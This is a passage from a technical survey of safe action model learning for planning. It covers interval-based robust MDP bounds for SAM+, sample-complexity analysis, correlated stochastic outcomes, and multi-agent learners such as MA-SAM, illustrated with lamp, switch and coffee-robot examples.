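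*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes such planning as a game in which the agent selects actions and an imaginary opponent, called nature, selects the probabilities that are worst for the agent. The result depends on whether nature must keep the same probabilities throughout. Suppose a plan needs an action to have some effect the first time and not the second, and the probability of that effect is between 0.4 and 0.6. If nature must fix one probability, the plan succeeds with probability at least 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If nature can choose again at each step, it can pick 0.4 and then 0.6, which lowers the worst case to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

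In Juba and Stern's definition, nature's choice of probabilities is fixed. Buffet and Aberdeen's planner lets nature choose again, which allows the planner to compute the worst case for each state and action separately. Because this only gives nature more options, the result is still a valid lower bound, though it is sometimes lower than necessary.

Not every planner for such models returns a valid bound. Juba and Stern point to the planner of Delgado and colleagues, but Schnitzer and colleagues object that it approximates the values of states, so it may overstate what a policy achieves. Newer methods avoid this problem. Schnitzer and colleagues' own planner returns a true lower bound, and *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* offers a general method that guarantees precision and also accepts intervals.

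### Multiplying the interval floors

Juba and Stern also give a simpler bound that needs no search for the worst model. For each trace by which the policy could reach the goal, they multiply the lowest probabilities that the intervals allow for its transitions, then add up these products. Within a transition, an effect that occurs contributes the lower end of its interval, and an effect that does not occur contributes one minus the upper end.

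In the coffee domain, the robot can fetch an umbrella, leave, buy coffee, return and deliver it. This plan never fails in reality, but SAM+'s intervals allow for a missing or unexpected effect at every step. With the realistic mix of 2,000 traces and the corrected intervals, each of the five steps contributes five factors of about 0.993 or 0.994, one per fluent. The product of all 25 gives a lower bound of about 0.85 on the plan's probability of success. Without the umbrella, the lower bound is 0 because the interval for getting wet on the way back reaches 1, so the planner chooses to take the umbrella.

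The simpler bound can be much too low when the robot can retry. Suppose a switch lit the lamp in 900 of 1,000 recorded presses, giving an interval of 0.836 to 0.964 for its success probability, and the robot may keep pressing. The lamp will eventually come on whatever the real probability in that range, so the maximin success probability is 1. The simpler bound adds 0.836 for success on the first press, 0.036 × 0.836 for success on the second, and so on. The total never exceeds about 0.867, because the calculation assumes a success probability of 0.836 when the switch works and 0.964 when it fails, and these cannot both be true.

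Schnitzer and colleagues tested a milder version of this shortcut, which multiplies interval ends within each step but still makes the probabilities of all next states add up to 1. Its results on seven benchmarks were between 8% and 36% worse than the exact worst case. In an aircraft collision problem, the guaranteed success rate fell from 0.73 to 0.65, but the calculation took 6 seconds instead of 42 minutes. A third method, the McCormick relaxation, adds inequalities that relate each product to the probabilities it came from. It matched the exact value to the printed precision on all seven benchmarks and took 44 seconds on the aircraft problem.

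### How uncertainty builds up over a long plan

Small errors in the probabilities matter more in longer plans. Suppose each step of a plan works with probability 0.9, one failure ends the attempt, and nothing else is uncertain. With 1,000 relevant transitions per action, the half-width is 0.064, so the lower bound on each step's success probability is 0.836. A ten-step plan then has a guaranteed success rate of 0.836¹⁰ ≈ 0.17, although its real rate is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The table gives the guarantee for other plan lengths and amounts of data, assuming the effect occurred in exactly 90% of the recorded transitions.

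| Steps | Real success rate | Guaranteed, 100 transitions | Guaranteed, 1,000 transitions | Guaranteed, 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

To keep the total loss constant, the intervals have to shrink in proportion to the plan's length. Their half-width falls only with the square root of the number of transitions, so a plan twice as long requires four times as many transitions.

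Effects that always occurred are much less of a problem. After 1,000 transitions their floor is 0.9924, so a ten-step plan has a guarantee of 0.93. But that counts only one effect per step. If the domain has ten fluents and any unexpected change would ruin the plan, the guarantee is the product of 100 factors of 0.9924, which is 0.47, even though the plan may never fail.

Buffet and Aberdeen saw a similar build-up in a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. They sampled 1,000 transitions for every state and action and used 95% intervals. Under the worst-case model, the expected time to get out was more than 2.5 times as long as under the average model.

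### What the completeness theorem promises

Wide intervals can make the guarantee useless, so Juba and Stern analyse how many traces SAM+ needs to make it good. They compare the learned model with the policies that produced the traces. As in SAM's theorem, problems are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. A possibly randomised planner supplies a policy for each problem, and executing that policy once gives one trace. Overall, the policies reach the goal with probability p and take L steps on average. They need not be optimal or known to the learner.

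The theorem requires

m ≥ 4096 |A|² |F|³ L² / ((1 − ε)⁴ ε⁴) · ln(4|F||A|/δ)

traces. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the training data, the maximin success probability in the SAM+ model, averaged over new problems, is at least p − ε. A robot that follows the best worst-case policy will therefore solve a new problem with probability at least p − ε.

This probability is taken over both the choice of problem and the randomness of execution. For example, p = 0.4 could mean that every problem has a 40% chance of success, or that half of the problems are impossible and the rest succeed 80% of the time. But the planner computes a separate bound for each problem, so a user can decline to run a policy whose bound is too low.

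Plans made with the learned model can also do better than the policies that produced the traces. In the coffee data, 1,010 of the 2,000 traces reach the goal, so p is about 0.5. The guarantee of 0.85 is higher because the planner can take the umbrella every time.

The trace count for SAM+ is useless as a practical estimate. For 10 fluents, 5 actions, an average of 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 1.3 quadrillion traces, while SAM's bound for a deterministic domain of the same size is about 1,130. Doubling the horizon L multiplies the SAM+ count by four, doubling the number of actions multiplies it by slightly more than four, and doubling the number of fluents multiplies it by slightly more than eight. Halving ε to 0.05 multiplies it by about 13. Reducing δ has much less effect, since making it 100 times smaller adds only about 56%.

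Juba and Stern report no experiments, so it is unclear from their paper how many traces SAM+ needs in practice. The coffee example reaches a useful guarantee with 2,000 traces, but it is tiny. Schnitzer and colleagues' experiments give some idea for larger problems. On the aircraft problem, which has 11,153 states, a learner that ignored the structure of the states reached a certain guarantee after a million traces. Learning a separate set of intervals for each component and planning with the McCormick relaxation gave the same guarantee after 60,000. However, their method assumes knowledge of which components influence which, and it explores the domain by choosing actions that look promising, whereas a safe learner can only use the traces it is given.

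### Where the trace count comes from

The proof divides the permitted loss ε among three causes:

1. Rare actions. Suppose the robot stops whenever its policy calls for an action that appears in fewer than a fraction ε/(4|A|) of traces. Over all such actions, this costs at most ε/4 of the success rate. Every other action will probably appear in at least one in 8|A|/ε of the training traces.
2. Rare situations. Even a common action may almost never occur while a particular literal is false. Stopping in those situations costs another ε/4. For the remaining literals, at least one in 32|A||F|/ε of the traces that contain the action will probably include a use of it with the literal false. These uses remove the superfluous precondition and provide the relevant transitions for the interval.
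3. Wide intervals. If no interval is wider than w, the floors of all possible next states add up to at least 1 − |F|w, so each step loses at most |F|w. Setting w = ε(1 − ε)²/(2|F|L) keeps the loss over an average of L steps below ε/2. An interval this narrow takes 8|F|²L²/((1 − ε)⁴ε²) · ln(4|F||A|/δ) relevant transitions.

Multiplying the three requirements gives half of the theorem's trace count. In the example with 10 fluents and 5 actions, the intervals can be at most 0.0004 wide, which takes about 100 million relevant transitions. The proof allows for the action to occur in only one in 400 traces, and for only one in 16,000 of those to supply a relevant transition. The total is so large because the theorem covers all three at once. If the action occurred in every trace, with the literal false each time, about 100 million traces would be enough.

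The paper handles the third step differently and wrongly assumes that a narrow interval can reduce the probability of a trace by only a small percentage. This is false for unlikely outcomes. If an outcome's real probability is 0.0002 and the interval is 0.0004 wide, the floor may be 0. Adding up the probability lost at each step, as above, repairs the argument without changing the theorem. The paper's definition of a "useful" action also has 1 − ε where the proofs require ε.

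### Converting the intervals to ordinary probabilities

Many planners accept PPDDL but not intervals. Juba and Stern therefore show how to turn the learned model into an ordinary PPDDL model, given a limit L′ on the length of a plan:

- Each interval becomes a single number. An effect that sometimes occurred gets its observed frequency, and one that always or never occurred gets the midpoint of its interval.
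- Wherever an interval is too wide, the literal becomes a precondition. The model then permits the action only in states where the literal is already true and the uncertain number does not matter.

With 10 fluents, 5 actions, L′ = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the conversion drops the precondition after about 18,800 relevant transitions if the effect always or never occurred, and after about 100 million if it sometimes occurred. With less data, the converted model may forbid actions that the interval model would allow with a weak guarantee.

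The conversion only adds preconditions, so every permitted action is still guaranteed to be applicable in the real domain. However, the planner's estimate of a policy's chance of success is no longer a lower bound and may be too high, because a midpoint can be higher than the real probability.

Juba and Stern's theorem limits the overestimate of a plan's success rate to a factor of 1 + ε for plans of at most L′ steps. This bound fails for some plans, as their own coffee example shows. With 100 copies of each trace, they assign a probability of 0.01 to the user getting coffee when the robot leaves without an umbrella, which in reality never happens. A plan that relies on it has a positive estimated success rate and a real one of zero, so the estimate exceeds any multiple of the real rate. (The example omits the extra preconditions, but they would not help, because the midpoint for an unseen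 effect stays above zero however much data there is.) The argument that repairs the first proof gives a weaker result here, that the estimate exceeds the real success rate by at most ε in absolute terms.

That is enough to prove the completeness theorem for the converted model, which guarantees a success rate of at least p − 3ε. One ε accounts for the overestimate, another for the possible underestimate of the best policy, and the third for policies that run too long, since the planner now considers only those of at most L/ε steps. The paper gives the same trace count as before, but the proof appears to need about 1/ε² times as many traces, because plans 1/ε times as long require intervals narrower by a factor of ε.

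### Success rates and the cost of failure

Stern and Juba could guarantee that a plan reaches its goal in a deterministic domain, but SAM+ guarantees only a minimum chance of success. If that minimum is 0.85, a robot may fail on 15% of its runs even when the learner and the planner work correctly.

The guarantee also treats all failures alike. If one policy succeeds with probability at least 0.90 but wrecks the robot when it fails, and another succeeds with probability at least 0.89 and at worst leaves the robot waiting in the office, the planner will choose the first. In the original coffee domain, getting wet carried a penalty that a planner could weigh against the value of the coffee. In Juba and Stern's version, getting wet and failing to bring the coffee count equally as failures.

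Adding a requirement to the goal prevents damage along the way only if the damage is permanent. The coffee robot has to be dry at the end, and no action dries it, so it must stay dry throughout. If some action could dry the robot, a policy that soaked it and then dried it would count as a complete success.

A user who cares about what happens on the way to the goal can give the planner a different objective. Schnitzer and colleagues' method also works with rewards, or with the probability of reaching the goal while avoiding certain states, and its bounds hold for these objectives too. SAM+'s completeness theorem does not cover them, because it compares policies only by how often they reach the goal. Even if every trace came from an operator who avoided dangerous states, the theorem would not guarantee that the learned model contains an equally careful policy.

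## What if one random outcome changes several facts at once?

When a robot drops a vase, the vase ends up broken, on the floor and out of the gripper. One event causes all three changes, but SAM+ learns a separate probability for each and treats them as independent. Suppose the robot drops the vase on one trip in ten. With enough data, SAM+ will correctly estimate a probability of 0.1 for each change. But the learned model multiplies these estimates, so it gives all three changes happening together a probability of 0.001, a hundred times too low. It also gives a total probability of 0.27 to outcomes where only some of the changes happen, such as the vase breaking while the gripper still holds it.

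Robots that handle objects often face this problem. *Learning structured transition models* (2018) describes a robot that pushes one object on a crowded table. Anything on top of the object or in its path may move too, so one push can change several positions at once.

PPDDL can describe such events, because one probabilistic effect can contain several literals:

(probabilistic 0.1 (and (on-floor) (broken) (not (held))))

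The independence assumption is therefore a restriction on what SAM+ can learn, not on what a planner can use.

### Correct probabilities, wrong guarantees

Two fluents are enough to make a plan's guarantee wrong. Suppose a switch controls a lamp and a fan, both off, and the robot can press it only once. Each device comes on with probability 0.5. The chance of reaching a goal then depends on the wiring:

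| Wiring | Both come on | At least one comes on |
|---|---|---|
| A loose fuse cuts off both or neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each device has its own loose contact | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A relay powers one device or the other | 0 | 1 |

SAM+ learns the same thing in all three cases. If each device came on in 500 of 1,000 recorded presses, the interval for each device's probability of coming on runs from 0.436 to 0.564 (for a domain with 10 fluents and 5 actions, at δ = 0.05). Leaving the other fluents aside, the planner computes a guaranteed probability of at least 0.436² ≈ 0.19 for having both devices on. With the relay, the real probability is zero. More data increases the error, because the guarantee rises towards 0.25 as the intervals narrow.

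The intervals are correct under all three wirings, since SAM+ estimates each probability separately and its proof for a single interval does not assume independence. The mistake is to multiply them, which assumes the effects are independent. A planner could instead add up the probabilities that each effect fails to occur. If each of ten required effects has a probability of at least 0.99, then all ten occur with probability at least 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.90, however they are correlated.

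Adding up the shortfalls lowers the guarantee only slightly when the effects are nearly certain. The plan to fetch coffee with an umbrella had a guarantee of about 0.85 under independence, and this method gives about 0.84. For the lamp and the fan, it gives a guarantee of zero, which is correct for the relay but useless for the loose fuse, where the real chance is 0.5. To tell these cases apart, a learner has to find out which effects occur together.

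### A short list of outcomes

Deng and Juba assume that each action has only a few possible outcomes, instead of assuming independence. An outcome is a set of literals, involving any number of fluents, that the action makes true together. Executing an action with k outcomes E₁ to E_k picks one at random, with probabilities p₁ to p_k, and applies all of its literals. In their terms, the distribution over sets of effects has small support.

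Carrying the vase has two outcomes, a safe trip or a drop that changes three fluents. The loose fuse and the relay also have two outcomes each. With separate loose contacts, the switch has four outcomes, because either device can come on without the other.

Each assumption covers cases that the other does not. An action with ten independent effects that each occur half the time has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes. A learner that relies on a short list of outcomes cannot handle this action efficiently, whereas SAM+ needs only ten probabilities. However, SAM+ cannot represent the dropped vase, which takes two entries in a list of outcomes.

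Deng and Juba first presented their algorithm at a workshop in 2023 and published it at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026. They claimed in the workshop abstract that their class of models "captures the benchmark domains used in stochastic planning", but in the 2026 abstract they claim only that it captures many of them.

### Why a transition can hide its outcome

Even a complete record of the states before and after an action may not show which outcome occurred. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) gives the example of painting an object, which may also scratch it. If the object was already scratched and is now painted, we can't tell whether painting scratched it again.

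SAM's rules about effects still apply to the one outcome that occurred. If E is the outcome behind a transition ⟨s, a, s′⟩, then

s′ \ s ⊆ E ⊆ s′.

Every literal that became true must belong to E, and no literal that is false afterwards can belong to it. Literals that were true both before and after may or may not belong. If three of a domain's 20 fluents changed, E could be any of 2¹⁷ = 131,072 sets. SAM could narrow these down by combining transitions because they all had the same effects, but when outcomes are random, the next transition may come from a different set of effects.

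SAM+ avoids the ambiguity for one literal at a time by ignoring transitions in which that literal was already true. Doing the same for whole outcomes would discard most of the data. If an action can make ten literals true, and each is independently false half the time beforehand, only one transition in 1,024 starts with all ten false.

Ambiguous transitions are still informative when the learner knows the possible outcomes. Suppose painting has a probability p₁ of only painting the object, p₂ of painting and scratching it, and p₃ of doing neither. The learner can tell which outcome occurred if the object was unscratched, but if it was already scratched, the learner can tell only whether it was painted, and how often that happens estimates p₁ + p₂. Each kind of starting state gives linear equations in the same unknown probabilities, which the learner can combine by regression. *Exploring compact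 reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* takes this approach and proves guarantees for it, but assumes the learner already knows each action's preconditions and possible effects.

### When traces cannot identify the outcomes

The problem is harder for a learner that must also discover the outcomes. Suppose every recorded press began with exactly one of the lamp and the fan on. In half of the traces the lamp was already on and the fan came on half the time, and in the other half the roles were reversed. The loose fuse, the separate contacts and the relay would all produce these data, so the learner could not tell them apart however many more traces of this kind it had.

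If both devices are off in a new problem, however, the chance that a press turns both on differs among the three wirings, so a learner that guarantees accurate predictions must forbid the press in that state. SAM's precondition rule would permit it, because the traces include a successful press with the lamp off and another with the fan off. Those traces show that the switch can be pressed when both are off, but not how likely each outcome is.

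The restriction is also unusual because it is an "or" condition: the learned model can permit the switch whenever the lamp or the fan is already on. If preconditions have to be plain lists of literals, the model must require one particular device to be on, either the lamp or the fan. Both versions are safe, but each permits a state that the other forbids, so there is no single strongest safe model of this form.

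The information the traces must contain depends on the number of possible outcomes. Suppose a learner knows, for every group of up to d literals, how often the action makes them all true when they were all false before. If the action has fewer than 2ᵈ outcomes, these frequencies determine all the outcomes and their probabilities.

The proof is short. Suppose two different lists agree on all these frequencies, and consider the effect sets to which they assign different probabilities. There are at least 2^(d+1) such sets:

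- For d = 0, there must be at least two, because the probabilities in each list add up to 1. If one set is more likely in the first list, some other set must be less likely.
- For larger d, choose a literal that some of these sets contain and others do not. Among the sets that contain it, the lists still agree on all groups of up to d − 1 literals, and by subtraction they also agree among the sets that lack it. Each part therefore contains at least 2ᵈ sets, which makes 2^(d+1) in total.

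Two lists with at most k outcomes each can differ on at most 2k sets. If k is less than 2ᵈ, that is too few, so the lists must be identical.

This suggests a simple rule for permitting actions, which is not Deng and Juba's algorithm but shows how a learner can restrict a model to states where the data determine its predictions. If an action has fewer than 2ᵈ outcomes, the learner permits it in a state only if, for every group of up to d literals that are false in that state, enough recorded uses of the action started with all of them false. With a single outcome, d is 1 and one recorded use per literal is enough, so the rule is the same as SAM's precondition rule. With two or three outcomes, d is 2, so the learner also has to check pairs, and it would forbid pressing the switch when both devices are off.

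The number of groups grows quickly with the number of outcomes. For a domain with 20 fluents, and so 40 literals, it is:

| Possible outcomes per action | Largest group to check | Groups per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 2 or 3 | 2 | 800 |
| 4 to 7 | 3 | 9,920 |
| 8 to 15 | 4 | 87,440 |

Any group that never appears in the traces can force the model to forbid some states. The learner must also estimate the frequencies from a finite sample, and small errors in these estimates can cause larger errors in the outcome probabilities. Its predictions can therefore be accurate only up to some tolerance.

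A related problem in learning theory shows why it helps to record the state before the action. *Beyond the Low-Degree Algorithm* (2018) studies mixtures of subcubes. Each sample comes from picking one of k patterns at random, setting the bits it specifies, and flipping a fair coin for each remaining bit. The states after an action would look like this if coin flips had set every fluent beforehand and nobody had recorded the results.

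For n bits, the paper gives an algorithm that learns the distribution in time n^(O(log k)). The algorithm may not recover the patterns and their probabilities, because different sets of patterns can produce the same distribution. For example, if a lamp is lit half the time before an action, it will be lit half the time afterward whether the action turns it on or off with equal probability or never affects it. Complete transitions distinguish these two actions, because the first changes the lamp on about half of its uses and the second never does.

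### What Deng and Juba guarantee

Like the other safe learners, Deng and Juba's algorithm learns offline from example traces, so it cannot try pressing the switch with both devices off. Their safety guarantee is that the learned model permits an action only in states where it describes the dynamics accurately.

When data is short, SAM+'s interval model can still permit an action, leaving the planner to assess the risk. Deng and Juba's guarantee is closer to the one for Juba and Stern's converted PPDDL model, which lets the robot act in fewer states when data is short.

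An accurate model predicts that the vase will be broken and on the floor in the same runs, so a planner can correctly calculate the chance of reaching a goal that involves both facts. The model does not remove the risk of dropping the vase.

The completeness guarantee applies when the example traces achieve goals drawn from some distribution. With high probability, the learned model then allows plans that achieve goals from the same distribution.

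The algorithm's running time and the number of traces it needs are polynomial when a constant bounds the number of outcomes per action. Such a guarantee still allows both to grow steeply with the number of outcomes. For illustration, |F|ᵏ, where F is the set of fluents and k the number of outcomes, is not Deng and Juba's own bound, but it is polynomial in |F| for any fixed k. With 20 fluents, it is 400 for two outcomes and about 10 trillion for ten. Their guarantee is therefore most promising for actions with a few distinct results, such as a grasp that works, misses or knocks the object over.

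The abstract reports no experiments, and a polynomial bound is little help in estimating how many traces are needed in practice, as with the bound for SAM+.

### Earlier learners of correlated outcomes

Before safe action model learning existed, Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, learned probabilistic rules that list an action's possible outcomes, each a set of changes that happen together. They assumed complete observations and dynamics that do not change over time, as SAM+ does, but they did not aim for a model whose predictions are safe to rely on.

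Pasula and colleagues argued that an ideal language would compactly describe every effect the agent might encounter and nothing else, because any extra capacity gives the learner more candidate models to consider. Requiring effects to be independent or lists of outcomes to be short limits that capacity. The dropped vase example shows what happens when such a limit excludes the real domain.

Pasula and colleagues searched for good rules greedily, improving them step by step without a guarantee of finding the best ones. One reason for such shortcuts is that finding the smallest effects that explain a log of transitions is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Deng and Juba's result is consistent with this because it guarantees polynomial time only when the number of outcomes is bounded.

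The older learner also grouped results that its rules did not explain into a "noise" outcome, which has a probability but no predicted next state. To plan with such a rule, the agent assumed that a noise outcome would leave the state unchanged, then reduced the value of that state by a fixed factor. If the unchanged state is worth 10 points and the factor is one half, the planner counts every unexplained result as 5 points. That may be reasonable when a block lands in an odd position, but it is far too optimistic when a vase is smashed.

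Pasula and colleagues judged their models by planning with them and measuring how well the agent did. Such a test can show that a model is useful on average, but it does not bound the chance of failure in a new problem. A safe learner has to establish that bound before the robot acts.

A more recent paper, *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (2025), describes a learner that collects the missing evidence itself. It sets tasks for an AI system whose inner workings are unknown, including agents built on large language models, and learns what the system can do and with what probability. The probabilities may depend on arbitrary conditions in the current state. The learner keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic model of each capability and uses them to choose the next task. For the switch, it could turn off the lamp and the fan and request a press, which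 would soon show whether the two come on together. A learner restricted to existing traces has to forbid that press until an operator happens to record one.

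## Which agent caused the change when several act at once?

SAM attributes every change in a transition to the transition's only action. It can't do this when one robot opens the door while another presses a switch and the lamp comes on. In a May 2026 paper, Mordoch and colleagues presented Multi-Agent SAM (MA-SAM), which learns safe action models from traces of several agents acting at once.

### Joint actions

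A joint action lists what each of k agents does in one step. Each of its k entries is either an action or "no-op", which means the agent does nothing. Every action in it must be applicable in the current state. The next state is given by the formula for a single action, applied to the pooled effects of all the actions.

If j agents act at once and a fact becomes true, any non-empty group of the j actions may have that fact as an effect. That gives 2ʲ − 1 possible explanations, which is three for two agents, seven for three and 1,023 for ten.

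Actions taken one after another can also look simultaneous if the state is recorded only at fixed intervals. Mordoch and colleagues give the example of an online shop that logs every customer's requests but rarely copies its whole database. If one customer buys an item and another opens its page between two copies, either request could be the reason the item then counts as browsed. Much the same uncertainty arises in EPI-SAM when a fluent's value is missing for several steps.

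### Learners that need the agents to take turns

Earlier learners mostly avoided the problem. *Learning Action Models for Multi-Agent Planning* (Zhuo, Muñoz-Avila and Yang, 2011) presents Lammas, which learns a model for each kind of agent from traces in which only one agent acts at a time. It builds constraints from pairs of consecutive actions by different agents. For example, if a truck drives to the airport and a hoist then unloads it there, Lammas adds a constraint that driving provides something unloading needs, and gives it more weight each time such a pair occurs. A solver then looks for the action models that satisfy the constraints with the greatest total weight. These models may violate some constraints, and the constraints may be wrong, so Lammas cannot guarantee that a plan will work. Mordoch and colleagues add that it cannot build these constraints when the agents act in the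 same step, because neither action comes immediately after the other.

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Planning with Black-Box Agents by Learning Action Models* (Mordoch, Portnoy and colleagues, 2022) uses SAM to plan for a team when the planner has no model of what its teammates can do. The method, Planning using Offline Learning (POL), rewrites the traces as if a single "super agent" had performed every action. The agent's identity becomes a parameter, so truck 1 loading a package becomes load(truck1, package, location). SAM learns a model of the super agent, an ordinary planner finds a plan, and POL assigns each action to its agent. The plans are as safe as SAM's, and SAM's bound on the number of traces grows only linearly with the number of agents.

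POL was tested on ten multi-agent benchmark domains with at most 16 training traces each. FAMA, the learner without a safety guarantee, produced models in only four of these domains and ran out of time or memory in the others. In those four, POL with SAM solved all the test problems. POL with FAMA solved all of them only in a block-stacking domain, and it solved none in an air travel domain because its plans contained inapplicable actions.

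In these experiments, too, only one agent acted at a time. There are two simple ways to use SAM when agents act together. One is to ignore every transition in which more than one agent acts, but this wastes data and leaves none if the agents always act simultaneously. The other is to treat each joint action as a separate action with its own preconditions and effects. This is safe, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent can take one of five actions or do nothing, four agents have 6⁴ − 1 = 1,295 joint actions, and ten have about 60 million. The learner would also learn nothing about a combination that appears in no trace, even if the traces contained plenty of data on each of its component actions.

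### What MA-SAM assumes

To learn about each action separately, MA-SAM needs assumptions about how simultaneous actions combine. Mordoch and colleagues require that:

- the preconditions of the actions do not contradict each other;
- the effects of the actions do not contradict each other;
- no action has an effect that contradicts another action's precondition;
- the actions have the same effects together as they have separately.

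For example, two trucks cannot load the same package in one step, because one truck's action would remove the package from the depot and the other's precondition requires it to be there. The last condition rules out cases such as a table that moves only when two robots lift it together.

The other assumptions are SAM's: complete records, deterministic effects, preconditions and effects that are plain lists of literals, and a different object for each parameter of an action. The traces must also identify the agent that performed each action. Mordoch and colleagues consider this realistic for web applications, whose logs often record each request with a user ID.

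These conditions also limit how much time can pass between two recorded states. Suppose that within one interval a robot opens a door, a second robot goes in and a third shuts the door. The door is shut in the states recorded before and after. If the learner treated the three actions as simultaneous, it would infer that a robot can enter through a shut door. The intervals must therefore be short enough that no action makes another action in the same interval possible or undoes its effects.

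### How MA-SAM works

SAM's "not a precondition" and "not an effect" rules still hold for every action in the joint action. If the lamp was dark beforehand, none of the actions requires it to be lit. If it is dark afterwards, none of them turns it on, because another action could not have turned it off in the same step. Only the "must be an effect" rule becomes weaker, since a literal becoming true now implies only that at least one of the actions has it as an effect.

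Mordoch and colleagues had already stated these rules in 2022 but did not implement them. MA-SAM turns them into an algorithm:

1. Start with all literals as preconditions of every action, and with no clauses about effects.
2. For each transition and each literal ℓ that is false before the joint action, delete ℓ from the preconditions of every action in it.
3. If ℓ is then true afterwards, add the clause IsEff(ℓ, a₁) ∨ … ∨ IsEff(ℓ, aⱼ), where a₁ to aⱼ are the actions performed in that step.
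4. For each literal ℓ that is false afterwards, add ¬IsEff(ℓ, a) for every action a in the joint action.
5. After the last transition, simplify the clauses by unit propagation. If the traces exclude an action as the cause of ℓ, delete it from every list of candidates for ℓ. If only one candidate remains on a list, that action must have ℓ as an effect.
6. Admit an action to the model only if, for every literal, the clauses confirm it as an effect, the clauses exclude it as an effect, or it is still a precondition. The action's effects are the confirmed ones.

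These are the same kind of IsEff clauses that EPI-SAM uses for actions at different times. Here each clause is either a list of candidates or a single exclusion, so unit propagation finds everything the clauses imply. If two candidates remain on a list, either one could lack the effect as long as the other has it, so a more powerful logic solver could not determine which one caused the change.

Mordoch and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with two transitions. Actions a₁ and a₂ occur together and a fluent becomes true. On another occasion a₁ occurs alone, and the same fluent stays false. If a₁ is open-door, a₂ is press-switch and the fluent is light-on, the example looks like this:

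| Joint action | Lamp before | Lamp after | Clause about light-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| open-door, press-switch | dark | lit | IsEff(light-on, open-door) ∨ IsEff(light-on, press-switch) |
| open-door, no-op | dark | dark | ¬IsEff(light-on, open-door) |

If the traces contained only the joint opening and pressing, MA-SAM would admit neither action. When the robot opens the door alone and the lamp stays dark, MA-SAM rules out open-door as the cause of the lamp lighting, which leaves press-switch. MA-SAM thus learns what the switch does without a transition in which a robot presses it alone.

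The paper lists no preconditions for either action, but it tracks only the positive literal, light-on. Under MA-SAM's rules, ¬light-on remains a precondition of both, because the lamp was off before every recorded use. The learned model therefore allows a robot to press the switch only when the lamp is off. An implementation that omitted this precondition, as the paper does, would be unsafe, because the traces do not show whether either action works when the lamp is on.

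How much a further transition reveals depends on what happens to the lamp. The next table shows what MA-SAM would know if a different transition, also starting in the dark, followed the joint opening and pressing:

| Further transition | Does open-door light the lamp? | Does press-switch light the lamp? |
|---|---|---|
| open-door alone, lamp stays dark | no | yes |
| open-door while a third robot sweeps, lamp stays dark | no | yes |
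| open-door alone, lamp comes on | yes | undecided |
| open-door and press-switch again, lamp comes on | undecided | undecided |

The transition with the sweeping robot is as useful as the one with open-door alone. When the lamp stays dark, MA-SAM can rule out every action in that step as a cause of the lamp lighting, so it may be able to separate the effects of actions even if no agent ever acts alone. But if the lamp comes on when the robot opens the door alone, MA-SAM cannot determine whether the switch also lights the lamp.

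A stronger assumption would settle that case. Jensen and Veloso (2007), in *Learning Non-Deterministic Multi-Agent Planning Domains*, assumed that actions in the same step always modify different facts. Each change then has exactly one cause, so if open-door lights the lamp, press-switch does not. Their learner must find which facts each action can modify. With 20 facts and 5 actions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, but the constraints on each fact are independent, so the learner can handle the facts one at a time. It then searches heuristically for a simple model that fits the data and stays close to an initial model. Jensen and Veloso do not guarantee that plans made with the learned model will work, and their learner also uses examples of inapplicable actions, which safe learners do not have. Mordoch and colleagues describe their algorithms as the first to learn action models from concurrent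 actions, but given this earlier work, that is true only for safe models.

### Parameters narrow down the candidates

When actions have parameters, MA-SAM can often rule out some actions as causes immediately, because an action can affect a fact only if its parameters include every object in the fact. In the online shop, suppose one customer buys an item, another browses the same item and a third rates a different item. If the first item then counts as browsed, the rating cannot be the cause because it did not involve that item, so the clause contains only buying and browsing.

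This clause applies to buying and browsing by any customer, for any item. If someone else later buys another item and it does not count as browsed, MA-SAM can conclude that browsing was the cause. Two customers browsing the same item at once also create no ambiguity, because both perform the same action. These inferences depend on knowing that the customers' actions share one definition. Otherwise, the learner has to treat each agent's version as a separate action and needs evidence about each.

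The running time is O(|A| · N² · k · T), where |A| is the number of actions, N the number of literals after matching their parameters to those of the actions, k the number of agents and T the number of transitions. Going through the transitions takes about k · N · T steps, or 160,000 for 4 agents, 40 literals and 1,000 transitions. Simplifying the clauses and checking the actions accounts for the rest of the bound, about 32 million steps with 5 actions. Doubling the number of agents doubles these figures, but it would roughly square the number of joint actions for a learner that treats each combination separately.

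### Why plans for the whole team are safe

SAM needs no admission test, because a transition that rules out a literal as a precondition also shows whether that literal is an effect. This may not hold when several agents act at once or when a value is missing. Suppose one robot opens the door in the dark while another presses the switch, and the lamp comes on. Light is then not a precondition of open-door, but the learner cannot tell whether it is an effect of open-door.

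MA-SAM deletes only literals that cannot be real preconditions, so the learned preconditions always include the real ones. Every clause it adds is true of the real domain, so it never confirms a false effect or excludes a real one. The admission test therefore ensures that any real effect missing from an admitted action is still among its preconditions. As in SAM, leaving out such an effect is harmless.

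This argument covers one action at a time, but Mordoch and colleagues prove that this is enough for the team, because a multi-agent model is safe exactly when each agent's model is safe. A safe multi-agent model must be correct for joint actions in which only one agent acts, so each agent's model must be safe. Conversely, if every agent's model is safe, each action in a permitted joint action is applicable, and under the assumptions the joint action has the combined effects of its individual actions.

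The paper's proof is brief about how the planner checks that simultaneous actions do not conflict. The planner can check this only with the learned model, which may lack some real effects. Suppose that open-door lights the lamp, but the lamp was already lit every time a robot opened the door in the recorded data. The learned action then has light-on as a precondition and no effect on the lamp. If another robot turned the lamp off in the same step, the real effects would conflict but the learned ones would not.

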